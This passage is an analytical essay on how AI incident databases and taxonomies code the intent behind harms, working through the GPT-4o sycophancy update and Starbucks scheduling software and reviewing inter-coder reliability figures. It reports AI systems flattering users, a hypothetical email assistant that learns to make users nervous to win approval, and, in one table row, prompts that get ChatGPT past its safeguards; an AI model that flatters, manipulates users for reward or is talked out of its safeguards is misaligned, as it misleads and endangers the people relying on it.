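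Slattery and colleagues first split Yampolskiy's causes into two fields, Cause and Intent, so that they could use the grid for coding. Each of these early fields had a level called "Both". The example for Cause was a mixed case, in which people program an AI to seek independence and it then starts improving itself. The example for Intent was a statement that AI "may have unfair bias", which could be intentional or unintentional.

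After a first round of trial coding, the team replaced Cause with Actor because coders found it hard to say where a cause began and ended. After a second round, it cut every field to two main levels plus "Other", leaving no "Both" option, because it judged that most risks fitted one of the two. Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One pointed out that a tool can do harm without being an actor, so the team renamed Actor to Entity. The team also rewrote its definitions of intent to make them less circular.

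The meaning of intent seems to have shifted. When the team first mapped Yampolskiy's grid, it classed a system that became dangerous on its own as unintentional, presumably because no person had wanted that outcome. In the finished database, it classed half of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes as intentional.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's taxonomy leaves cases out because it presumes that a system's creators share a single intention. They had in mind several systems with different objectives, but the objection also applies to one company with one model. At OpenAI, the people who wrote the Model Spec wanted a model that didn't flatter, those who added the thumbs-up reward wanted replies that users liked, and the engineers choosing between finished versions looked partly at whether users came back. Someone coding the incident could record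 the intention of whoever had the authority to release the product, but that would leave out what the rest of the staff knew. The MIT taxonomy formally covers every case because it has an "Other" category, but it still allows only one entry for intent.

Two branches of Critch and Russell's decision tree are relevant here. One covers harms that turn out worse than the creators expected. Their example is an invented email assistant that learns from positive feedback each time a user sends a message it suggested. The assistant gets more of this feedback when it makes users nervous about the people they are writing to, so it learns to do that, although the company never designed it to. The other branch covers wilful indifference. In its story, a company's automated A/B tests favour harming users and its employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy.

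The GPT-4o update looks more like the email assistant, unless the people who approved the release knew of specific warnings. Unlike the MIT intent field, the tree thus separates unforeseen harms from disregarded ones.

### Coding what the source presents

One person extracted each risk in the repository from its source, and another coded it. Three authors shared the coding and discussed cases with the team when necessary. They coded each risk as its source presented it, without inferring intent. This approach comes from grounded theory, a research method in which researchers try to draw categories from the material rather than from their own assumptions.

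This rule stops coders from guessing at motives, but it also means that a paper's grammar can determine the code. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some authors who write about bias probably hold developers ultimately responsible, but that phrases such as "the model generates" led coders to enter AI as the cause. By the same logic, "chatbots flatter their users" would be coded as a risk from AI and "companies train chatbots to flatter" as a risk from humans, even if both authors meant the same thing.

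Coders mark a risk as "Other" when it fits more than one level of a field. The example for intent is an AI system that infringes people's privacy, which could happen deliberately or by accident. Mixed cases therefore generally go under "Other" too. If a paper explains that companies reward approval and that models then learn to flatter, it names both humans and an AI system as causes, and it describes an intended choice with an unplanned result. A coder who considered only the result could still defend "unintentional".

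The "Other" code also covers every risk whose source doesn't specify intent. A risk described in detail as the combined result of a deliberate choice and an accident therefore gets the same code as one described with no mention of intent.

The team used the opposite default rule for a risk's domain (privacy, misinformation and so on). Many risks belong to several domains, and coders put each of these in the most relevant one. If they had done the same for intent, "Other" would contain mostly risks with no stated intent, and the mixed cases would be coded as either intentional or unintentional.

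### Why "Other" nearly disappears for real incidents

In the 2025 version of the repository, 34% of coded risks were intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% "Other". The 2026 article reports 35% intentional and 35% unintentional, which leaves about 30% for "Other". These percentages are based on how papers describe risks, so they don't show how often AI harms are intentional.

By contrast, the AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and only 12 as "Other", even though the definition of "Other" on its page covers harms that may occur both intentionally and unintentionally.

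| Field | "Other" among risks, 2025 | "Other" among risks, 2026 | "Other" among incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | 20% | 21% | 0.8% |
| Intent | 31% | about 30% | 1.2% |
| Timing | 25% | 25% | 0.8% |

A language model produced the codes for the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool, which sends the reports on an incident to Claude Sonnet. In a single request, the model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns the codes for domain, entity, intent and timing. In a second request, it rates how severe the harms were, without the commentary from the original reports, which Mylius removed after finding that it contributed to misclassifications. The first request still includes that commentary, so an indignant article could perhaps push the intent code towards "intentional".

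Part of the fall in "Other" is expected because the material changed from risks to incidents. A risk such as "infringement of privacy" covers thousands of possible events, some deliberate and some not, whereas an incident is one event involving particular people. The effect is clearest for timing. An incident requires a harm or a near harm, which nearly always happens when a product is in use, and the model coded 97% of incidents as post-deployment, as expected.

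The incidents also cover a different mix of harms from the repository's risks. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 988 incidents, and a scammer's intent is usually clear. The five most common subdomains among the incidents contain 750 of them. If "Other" were as common in each of these as it is among the repository's risks in the same subdomain, it would apply to about 146 of the 750, or 19%. By this rough estimate, the mix of harms might explain a fall in the share of "Other" from 31% to about 19%, but it can't explain a fall to 1%.

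The rest could be due to fuller information. Incident reports are longer than a line in a taxonomy and often record who did what. This explanation seems weaker for intent than for timing, because evidence of what a company expected is usually in its internal records, not in the news. The GPT-4o update is about as well documented as such cases get, but it is still unclear what the people who approved it had heard about sycophancy.

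The way the tool handles uncertainty could also matter. It gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information for reliable classification. A doubtful case can therefore get a definite code with low confidence, where a human coder would have used "Other". The human coders also left 135 risks uncoded for lack of information. Counting all of these as "Other" would widen the gap, because its share for intent would then be as high as 37%.

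Finally, the model may tend to choose definite answers. It may also infer intent from context, which the human coders were told not to do. Mylius's article doesn't give the prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether it included the same instruction or explained that "Other" was meant for cases that fit both levels.

The available counts can't separate these last explanations, because the coder and the material changed at the same time, and perhaps the instructions did too. Testing them would require people to code the same incidents, or the model to code the repository's risks. The pilot in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the model's codes with an expert consensus on only 10 incidents, too few to estimate how often people would choose "Other". Mylius's own spot-checks were of severity, and the ratings for roughly 20% of incidents differed from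 a human's by one or two points. He advises readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative.

Whatever the exact split, a rate of 1% is hard to believe when the evidence so rarely shows what a company expected.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the proportions of incidents with an intentional cause and of incidents involving fraud and scams have both been rising. The rise is probably real, since fraud is easy to recognise. But "Other" is almost empty, so the mixed cases must be in the intentional and unintentional groups, where people reading trends from the data can't filter for them.

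### Coding the GPT-4o update

The five decisions in the GPT-4o table all have "Human" as their entity, because people at OpenAI made them. The intent and timing codes depend on which outcome the coder has in mind.

| Decision | Timing | Intent, if the outcome is flattery | Intent, if the outcome is serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the thumbs-up reward | Pre-deployment | Unintentional, on OpenAI's account | Unintentional |
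| Favour HH after A/B tests | Other, since some users already had the model | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Release HH despite testers' doubts | Post-deployment | Intentional if those who approved it expected sycophancy; unintentional if they had heard only of a vague unease | Unintentional |
| Restore GG | Post-deployment | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Keep GPT-4o as the default until August | Post-deployment | Intentional | Unintentional at first, arguably intentional as reports of harm came in |

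In the fourth row, OpenAI restored GG to reduce the flattery but had reason to expect that some would remain, and the taxonomy counts an expected outcome as intentional. Oddly, any flattery after the repair is therefore coded as intentional, while the flattery from the release that made the repair necessary may be coded as unintentional. Any definition that counts foreseen side effects as intended will produce this result when a decision-maker chooses the less harmful of two options.

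A third possible outcome is replies that users like, which OpenAI plainly intended. That outcome isn't a harm, so a coder who enters "intentional" because of it has coded OpenAI's choice instead of the result of that choice.

The classification also depends on whose expectations count. The engineers who added the reward may have expected nothing bad, while some of the Model Behavior team expected trouble from HH. Researchers outside the company had been measuring sycophancy for years and could have predicted the direction of the change, if not its size. Slattery and colleagues refer to an outcome of "an entity pursuing a goal", which suggests that the entity's own expectations count. That rules out the outside researchers but doesn't settle which of the two teams' expectations to use.

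If the coder enters "AI" as the entity, the question becomes whether the model acted intentionally. Many news stories would lead coders to make this choice because their sentences have ChatGPT as the subject, praising a bad idea or encouraging someone to act on impulse. One coder might reason that the model was pursuing approval and that flattery was the expected way to get it, and so enter "intentional". Another might reply that a model has no expectations in the relevant sense and that its makers did not expect this behaviour, and so enter "unintentional". The second coder has named the AI as the cause but gone back to judging intent from the humans' point of view.

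The update could reasonably go into any of three subdomains, and in the 2025 version of the repository the usual code for intent is different in each.

| Subdomain | How the update could fit | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trusted the model too much | 12% | 61% | 27% |
| Exposure to toxic content | The model encouraged harmful actions | 11% | 26% | 64% |
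| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The model won approval at users' expense | 50% | 13% | 36% |

Under the written rules, the episode as a whole best fits "Other" for intent, because the five decisions don't all fall under the same level. For entity, a coder working from OpenAI's accounts would enter "Human", while one who emphasises the interaction between the reward and what the model learned from it would enter "Other". A coder who had only a news story about a flattering chatbot could just as defensibly enter "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment".

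### The case for simple categories

Slattery and colleagues kept the scheme simple partly to make risks easier to compare and count. They found that existing taxonomies used the same word for different risks and different words for the same risk, and that many had overlapping categories. In their scheme, the categories exclude one another, so each risk counts once and the shares add up to 100%. The three short fields are also quick to learn, and users can combine them with each other and with the domains to get more detail. The researchers acknowledge that they may have traded accuracy for clarity, and they invite others to extend the database.

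Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 article that many risks come from the interaction of human decisions and AI behaviour, and that assigning them to one or the other is a simplification. Their definition of "Other" for entity now explicitly mentions such interaction, unlike the earlier definition. The share of risks classified as "Other" only rose from 20% to 21%, so the change may have been mostly in wording. They also note that the taxonomies they drew on rarely discussed these interactions.

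The same article suggests that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI systems with technical standards. This division doesn't work very well for GPT-4o, because the most obvious remedy is to change the reward and test for sycophancy before release, which requires people to make different decisions about a technical system. The 2025 version is more cautious and notes that many risks that papers present as being about AI actually require a human to do something differently.

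The need for mutually exclusive categories doesn't justify dropping "Both", because coders can reserve "Intentional" and "Unintentional" for risks where only one applies. The reason to drop it is that a fourth level takes more effort to learn and apply, and the team judged that most risks didn't need it. But almost a third of the risks fell under "Other" for intent, and without "Both" it is impossible to tell how many of them were mixed and how many came from papers that didn't address intent.

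## Georgetown's three schemes for coding intent

In 2021, before the MIT taxonomy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, created a scheme that required coders of the AI Incident Database to decide about intent. It has since published two more, and each of the three treats intent differently. If a system works just as its owner expects and someone gets hurt as a side effect, the harm is "deliberate or expected" under the 2021 scheme but unintentional under the 2025 one.

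### 2021: whether the system acted as expected

The 2021 scheme had a field called "probable level of intent". According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders entered "Deliberate or expected" if the evidence showed, or made it very probable, that the system had behaved roughly the way at least one responsible person or organisation thought it would. They entered "Accident" if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "Unclear" if the evidence was contradictory or insufficient. CSET's coders classed 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected.

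The test for "Deliberate or expected" applies to the system's behaviour, not the harm. If the company in the heart-medication example expected its chatbot to flatter people, the man's hospital stay would count as deliberate or expected, even if nobody there had imagined that flattery could put someone in hospital.

The MIT definition leaves open whose expectations count when staff disagree. Under the 2021 scheme, the words "at least one" mean that one responsible party's expectation is enough. Elsewhere in the scheme, the responsible party is whoever had operational control over the system, or control over those who did. If "responsible" has the same meaning in both places, the expectation of a tester who foresaw harm but could not stop the release would not count.

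Four incidents out of 100 is surprisingly few for such a broad test. Coders may have held back because the evidence had to make the answer at least highly likely. They may also have read "deliberate" in its everyday sense. The note beside the code on a single incident's page, such as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 10*, describes the choice as accident, intentional or unclear and doesn't mention expectation. Anyone who reads only that note will think the category is much narrower than it is.

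A separate field recorded what had gone wrong inside the system. Coders entered "Specification" for 45 incidents, meaning that the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator actually wanted. This fits many mixed cases fairly well, such as a system that is rewarded for approval and learns to flatter. A researcher could combine the two fields to look for accidents that began with a badly chosen objective, which can't be identified from the intent field alone.

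### 2023: whether someone built the system to do harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced the second scheme, which drew on CSET's experience of coding about 100 incidents. Its question about intent is "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, if the system was designed to do harm, coders also record whether the reported harm was the expected one. A guided weapon that hits its target and one that hits a hospital by mistake would therefore get different codes.

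This changed the test from expectation to purpose. Of the four relations to a harm, only "aimed at" is now coded as "yes". A company that knew its chatbot would hurt people and a company that had no idea would both be coded as "no", provided neither wanted anyone hurt.

The question covers systems that someone "developed or deployed" to do harm, but its definition mentions only design. Suppose a scammer uses an ordinary voice-cloning program to impersonate someone's daughter. The answer to the question as worded is yes, because the scammer deployed the program to do harm. Under the definition, the answer is no, because nobody designed the program for that.

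Intent also became less important to the scheme as a whole. Hoffmann and Frase list it among several extra characteristics, such as whether a child was involved, that have no effect on whether an incident counts as an AI harm. That depends mainly on whether an AI system's behaviour directly harmed somebody or something, or put them at reasonable risk of harm. In their example, a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not an AI harm. Coders can often judge causation from news reports, but they can seldom tell from them what a company intended.

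The charts on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page cover fields such as economic sector and level of autonomy but not intentional harm, so they offer no figures to compare with those from 2021. According to CSET's (2023) project page for the scheme, coders applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

### 2025: six mechanisms of harm

The third scheme grew out of that work. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents by how the harm came about, using six mechanisms that it groups into intentional and unintentional ones.

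| Group | Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional | Harm by design | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Intentional | Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan faking celebrities' voices to spread hate |
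| Intentional | Attacks | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards |
| Unintentional | AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the people in a benefits programme |
| Unintentional | Failures of human oversight | People working with the system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers who invalidated more than half of the English tests flagged by a voice-recognition system, although it had flagged 97% of all tests |
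| Unintentional | Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in the setting where it is used | A gunfire detector in Chicago that sent police out so often that they answered emergency calls more slowly |

An incident is "intentional" here if anyone intended harm. In misuse that person is the user, and in an attack it is the attacker. The developer's intent makes an incident intentional only in harm by design. This fits Hoffmann's purpose of identifying whose behaviour a policy needs to change. CSET's short explainer *Understanding AI Harms* likewise groups harmful design and misuse as intentional harm.

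The 2021 and 2025 schemes give very different results for the gunfire detector. From the police department's point of view, the detector was presumably working properly, so the slower responses would be "deliberate or expected" under the 2021 test. Under the 2025 scheme they are an unintentional side effect, which is closer to what most people mean by intent.

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already coded. Because those incidents weren't randomly selected, she then checked the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200. In another 48, someone had meant harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the harm was by design or by misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model an offender used. A fake nude, for example, might come from an app built for the purpose or from an ordinary image generator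 that someone had misused. The number of harm-by-design cases in the sample is therefore uncertain by up to 48, or 24% of the incidents.

An incident can have several mechanisms, so the totals exceed 200. Allowing several is an advantage over the MIT intent field, which allows only one entry. A coder could record a mixed case as both an AI failure and harm by design, but only if the developer had a harmful purpose. None of the six mechanisms describes a company that makes a deliberate choice for ordinary commercial reasons and ignores the risk.

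The sample doesn't show how common each mechanism is in the world. The database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann suspects that it contains too few integration harms compared with more newsworthy misuse. She also leaves out harms that build up without a distinct event, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Much of the harm from engagement optimisation could be of this kind.

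### Counting unclear cases as unintentional

Hoffmann acknowledges that "intentionality is a spectrum", running from consequences nobody could have foreseen to obvious intent. In between, she places negligent failure to consider what a system might do and reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. These cases make it hard to tell harm by design from integration harm, and settling them would take knowledge of a company's internal decisions that outsiders generally lack. She treats such cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent.

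There is a good case for this rule. Accusing a company of designing a product to hurt people is serious, and a coder with only three news articles lacks the evidence to do so. Most companies sell products to make money, so without other evidence a side effect is usually the more likely explanation. A fixed rule also keeps coders from relying on their own opinions of the company when evidence is missing. And if the harm was a side effect, Hoffmann's proposed remedy for integration harm, assessing a system's likely impact before anyone deploys it, is more useful than banning products built to do harm.

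The objection is that the rule treats missing evidence as a finding that the harm was unintentional. Someone who reads "unintentional" in a dataset can't tell whether a coder found signs of an accident or found nothing. If CSET had applied such a rule to the 24 unclear incidents in 2021, it would have reported 96 accidents instead of 72 with no new evidence about those 24.

The rule's errors also all lower the count of harm by design. In a sample with 10 clear cases of harm by design and 20 edge cases, 5 of which the companies secretly intended, the dataset would show 10 cases instead of 15. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the rule makes no errors in the other direction to offset it. Companies that keep secrets well would also look more innocent than companies whose emails come out in court. Hoffmann doesn't report how many of the 200 incidents the rule decided, so readers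 can't tell how much it lowered the count.

It also isn't clear what counts as evidence to the contrary. Her examples of harm by design include online marketplaces, such as Naver and Amazon India, that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products. If a public accusation is enough to put these companies in that category, the lawsuits alleging that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic might be enough to reclassify the GPT-4o update. If proof is required, the marketplaces may not belong in the category.

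The rule seems reasonable for describing a single company but poor for producing statistics. Atherton and McGregor explain that the database's editors don't judge every factual claim, but entering "unintentional" without evidence comes close to judging one. Hoffmann's treatment of the 48 incidents suggests a better approach. Where she couldn't tell design from misuse, she counted the incidents separately and said so. She could have done the same with the edge cases, though her chart would have been less tidy.

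Better evidence would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a leaked memo proves that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The harm is no longer clearly unintentional, but it isn't by design either, because the company didn't build the product for a harmful purpose. Hoffmann suggests that future work could use finer categories of intent.

### Starbucks and its scheduling software

Hoffmann's example of an integration harm with one-sided priorities is a scheduling algorithm at Starbucks. The software assigned shifts based on predicted customer numbers. This saved the company money, but employees' shifts kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann reasons that Starbucks failed to consider its staff's needs but is unlikely to have used the software to cause them hardship.

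Hoffmann's argument rules out only that Starbucks aimed at the harm. The company might still have foreseen it, since matching staff to customers hour by hour obviously makes hours less regular. Or it might have known of the risk and gone ahead because it thought the savings were worth it. The two-way split classes the harm as "unintentional" in either case.

The marketplaces were presumably after money too, but they could reasonably be treated differently from the scheduling software because the harm is more closely tied to the goal. A search ranking can't favour one seller without pushing others down, so the harm to rivals is part of the plan. Scheduling software could in principle save money and still give people regular hours. However, the definitions of the mechanisms don't mention how closely the harm is tied to the goal.

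The same case has three different codes for intent. CSET's coders entered "Unclear" under the 2021 scheme, Hoffmann treats it as unintentional, and the language model that applies the MIT taxonomy entered "Intentional", with AI as the entity.

Each code is defensible. The MIT definition counts an expected outcome as intentional, and irregular hours were easy to expect. "Unclear" may reflect doubt about whether Starbucks used the software, which Kronos made. According to a fuller copy of the record in the AI Incident Database, Starbucks would neither confirm nor deny this. But a researcher counting intentional harms would include or exclude the case depending on which field they filtered by.

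A single intent code also can't change partway through an incident, even if the company learns of the harm. The Starbucks incident is dated 14 August 2014, when the New York Times described the schedules of a barista and single mother in San Diego. Whatever Starbucks knew before the article, it almost certainly knew of the problem afterwards. In 2015, a Starbucks executive urged managers to "go the extra mile" to improve schedules, and a survey published by the Center for Popular Democracy, a campaign group, suggested that the company was still breaking its promise of predictable hours. Any hardship that continued after the article is hard to call unforeseen, as is any harm from GPT-4o that continued after the public complaints.

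### Coding the GPT-4o update under the three schemes

CSET stopped coding incidents ten months before OpenAI released the update. The table applies CSET's three schemes to the five decisions, with flattery as the behaviour in question.

| Decision | 2021: probable level of intent | 2023: developed or deployed to do the harm? | 2025: mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the thumbs-up reward | Accident, on OpenAI's account | No | AI failure |
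| Favour HH after A/B tests | Accident, unless someone in charge recognised the flattery | No | AI failure |
| Release HH despite testers' doubts | Unclear, because accounts differ on how explicit the warnings were | No | AI failure |
| Restore GG | Deliberate or expected | No | AI failure or integration harm |
| Keep GPT-4o as the default until August | Deliberate or expected | No | AI failure or integration harm |

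Only the 2021 scheme distinguishes between the five decisions. The other two code all of them as unintentional, although OpenAI knew far more by the summer than it had in early April. The drawback of the 2021 scheme is that its codes would stay the same if the outcome were a serious injury. Once OpenAI expected GG to flatter people somewhat, any result of the flattery would count as "deliberate or expected", including a psychotic episode that nobody had thought possible.

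OpenAI wrote that the model had tried to please users "in ways that were not intended". Taken at face value, this answers the 2023 question but not the 2021 one, because people often expect things they don't intend.

The 2025 codes depend on what the model was supposed to do. It malfunctioned by the standard of the Model Spec's instruction not to flatter, but it scored quite well on the reward. "AI failure" suits the first three decisions because Hoffmann describes failures as behaviour that developers generally don't expect. By the time OpenAI restored GG, it expected some flattery, which points towards integration harm. But that category is for systems that work as intended, and OpenAI was trying to remove the flattery. A known fault that a company leaves in place while working on a repair doesn't fit either definition well.

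Hoffmann's category for failures of human oversight covers people who work alongside a system and should catch its mistakes, such as a driver supervising an autopilot. It doesn't cover managers who decide whether to launch a product, so it excludes the release of HH, even though managers went ahead after testers noticed something wrong.

### Recording causes instead of intent

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains CSET's 2023 scheme, the MIT taxonomy and a third, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which does not cover intent. Pittaras and McGregor designed it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* to record what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm.

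Coders mark each entry as "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they only think it more likely than usual. They link the entry to the relevant passage in a news report and add a comment explaining their reasoning. If the reports don't describe how a system worked, coders look at earlier incidents with the same goal and draw on expert knowledge.

In one worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal, translation, is obvious from news reports, but coders have to infer its likely faults, such as too little training data in Arabic dialects, from what experts know about similar systems.

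Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Experts with doctoral-level training marked roughly 49% of the entries "known" and 51% "potential", meaning they were unsure. They usually listed several technical causes per incident, 3.8 on average. A scheme that allowed only one definite answer would not have recorded their uncertainty or the multiple causes.

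For Starbucks, coders entered "Underspecification" as a known failure and faulty tuning as a potential one. An underspecified system has a goal that leaves out something important, in this case presumably the workers' need for regular hours. The "Underspecification" label is more useful to an engineer than "Unclear" or "Intentional" because it suggests what to change. "Known" seems overconfident, though, because Starbucks hadn't confirmed that it used the software.

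A coder could treat GPT-4o the same way, listing user feedback as a known part of the training and a badly weighted reward as a potential cause of the flattery. The cause would be "potential" because OpenAI has not published a test of what happens without the thumbs-up signal. This entry would point to the reward, which none of the CSET or MIT intent codes do. But it would be the same whether OpenAI's managers had ignored a clear warning or never received one, so it would be little help in deciding how much the company was to blame.

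## Whether coders agree: reliability tests of incident and injury records

A coder could defensibly class the GPT-4o update as intentional, unintentional or unclear, depending on the scheme and on which outcome the coder considers. To measure how often coders disagree, researchers have two or more people code the same cases separately, then compare the results. Several teams have done this for AI incidents, but they mostly tested fields such as the type of harm or the technical cause, and none reports a separate figure for intent. The closest evidence on intent comes from studies that checked hospital records of gunshot wounds against clinicians' notes, and from experiments on how people use the word "intentionally".

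### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two coders put in the same category. It can be misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders classify 100 incidents like this:

| | Coder B: unintentional | Coder B: intentional | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: unintentional | 90 | 4 | 94 |
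| Coder A: intentional | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 92 incidents. Each codes 94% of incidents as "unintentional", so they would agree on about 88.7% even if they assigned their codes at random in those proportions (0.94 × 0.94 for "unintentional" plus 0.06 × 0.06 for "intentional").

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *SoK* (2026), a study of factors that influence responses to cybersecurity incidents, $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance:

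$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a commonly used scale, 0.29 counts as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

The low kappa here reflects a real problem for anyone studying the intentional incidents, because each coder lists six and only two incidents are on both lists. If the codes were evenly balanced, with the coders agreeing that 46 incidents were intentional and 46 unintentional and disagreeing on the other eight, percentage agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

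Kappa is also unreliable for rare codes. If the coders had agreed that one of the eight disputed incidents was intentional, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), two researchers coded interviews with people who had used image-making tools. A code that came up once got a perfect kappa of 1.00, and one that came up three times got 0.00. The researchers warned that the problem was worst for their intent codes, because one kind of intent was far more common than the rest.

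A kappa's uncertainty interval shows how precise the estimate is. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on reported incidents. The kappa is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

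A high kappa can also hide complete disagreement about a rare code. CSET's 2021 coding had 72 accidents, 24 unclear incidents and 4 that were deliberate or expected. Two coders could agree on the first 96 but disagree on the last four, each calling a different two deliberate and the other two accidents. Kappa would still be 0.90, although they had not agreed on a single deliberate incident. A study of intent coding would therefore need to report agreement for each code as well as an overall score.

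### MIT's pilot with ten incidents

The most relevant test is a pilot that the MIT AI Risk Repository published in June 2026, because it used the taxonomy and the kind of reports on which the AI Incident Database's current intent codes are based. The team compared eight language models' classifications of 10 incidents with the consensus of two reviewers who had backgrounds in AI research. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and could use only the reports. They classified the incidents separately, then discussed their differences to reach a consensus.

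The reviewers' agreement with one another was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. MIT weighted each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

Weighting makes sense only for ordered categories, and MIT's levels for intent (intentional, unintentional and other) have no order. The pilot therefore used simple percentage agreement for the causal taxonomy. A scheme with the four relations to a harm could use weights, because "disregarded" is closer to "unforeseen" than "aimed at" is.

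MIT reports a single score for the whole causal taxonomy, pooling 30 ratings of entity, intent and timing from 10 incidents, with no separate result for intent. Pooling could hide disagreement about intent. If the reviewers had agreed on timing in all 10 incidents, on entity in 9 and on intent in only 5, the pooled score would still be 80%. Timing is also easy to agree on. The model that coded the AI Incident Database classed 97% of incidents as post-deployment, and two coders who each applied that label at random to 97% of incidents would agree about 94% of the time.

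All eight models matched the reviewers' consensus on the causal taxonomy more often than the reviewers had matched each other. On its public tracker, MIT describes its tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. This comparison favours the models. For example, if two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time (both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%). If their discussions always lead them to the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time matches the consensus 70% of the time. That exceeds the experts' 68% agreement with each other, even though the model is less accurate than either expert.

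The sample is also tiny. If a model matches the consensus on eight of ten incidents, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. MIT acknowledges that differences of one or two incidents could be due to chance, and plans a larger study.

The models did worst on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of the eight, to read the models' reasoning, especially where they had gone wrong, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline. But the team tested it on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, so the result doesn't show whether the clarifications would help on new incidents. MIT intends to hold back some incidents for future tests, which would fix this.

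### Tests of other schemes

Other studies have tested people on related tasks. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether incidents matched a precise description, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) classified breakdowns in companies' AI services.

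| Material | What people coded | Agreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents involving children | Type of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Incidents involving children | Main failure behind the harm | Alpha 0.67 |
| Incidents involving children | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Kappa 0.58 |
| Self-driving vehicles | Whether the incident matches a description | Mean kappa 0.56 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Whether the incident matches a description | Mean kappa 0.68 |
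| Attacks on AI systems | Tags across the whole taxonomy | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |
| Breakdowns in AI inference services | Root cause | Kappa 0.89 |
| Breakdowns in generative AI cloud services | Root cause | Kappa 0.93 |

These measures aren't strictly comparable. Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but can handle more than two coders and missing answers. The Jaccard index, which doesn't correct for chance, is the number of tags that two coders share divided by the number that either used. If one coder tags an incident "data, model, query" and another tags it "model, query, code", they share two of four tags, so the index is 0.5.

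Agreement was highest for the breakdowns, probably because the coders had good evidence. For the cloud services, they could read the engineers' discussions of what had gone wrong. The categories were also technical, and the coders had practised and refined their rules beforehand. The cloud study's figure of 0.93 probably overstates agreement, because it was the best result from several rounds of labelling. Still, both studies suggest that people can code causes reliably when they have a company's internal records. Technical records may not help as much with intent, since an engineer's note that a server ran out of memory contains nothing about what the managers expected.

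The study of children's incidents comes closest to testing whether coders agree about intent. Jiao and colleagues found some of the lowest agreement at the boundary between improper and malicious use, which depends largely on what the user meant to do. They coded 228 of the 297 incidents whose main failure was misuse as malicious, so disagreement at this boundary could noticeably change how much deliberate harm the dataset appears to contain. They treat all their findings about failures as provisional because, by convention, an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

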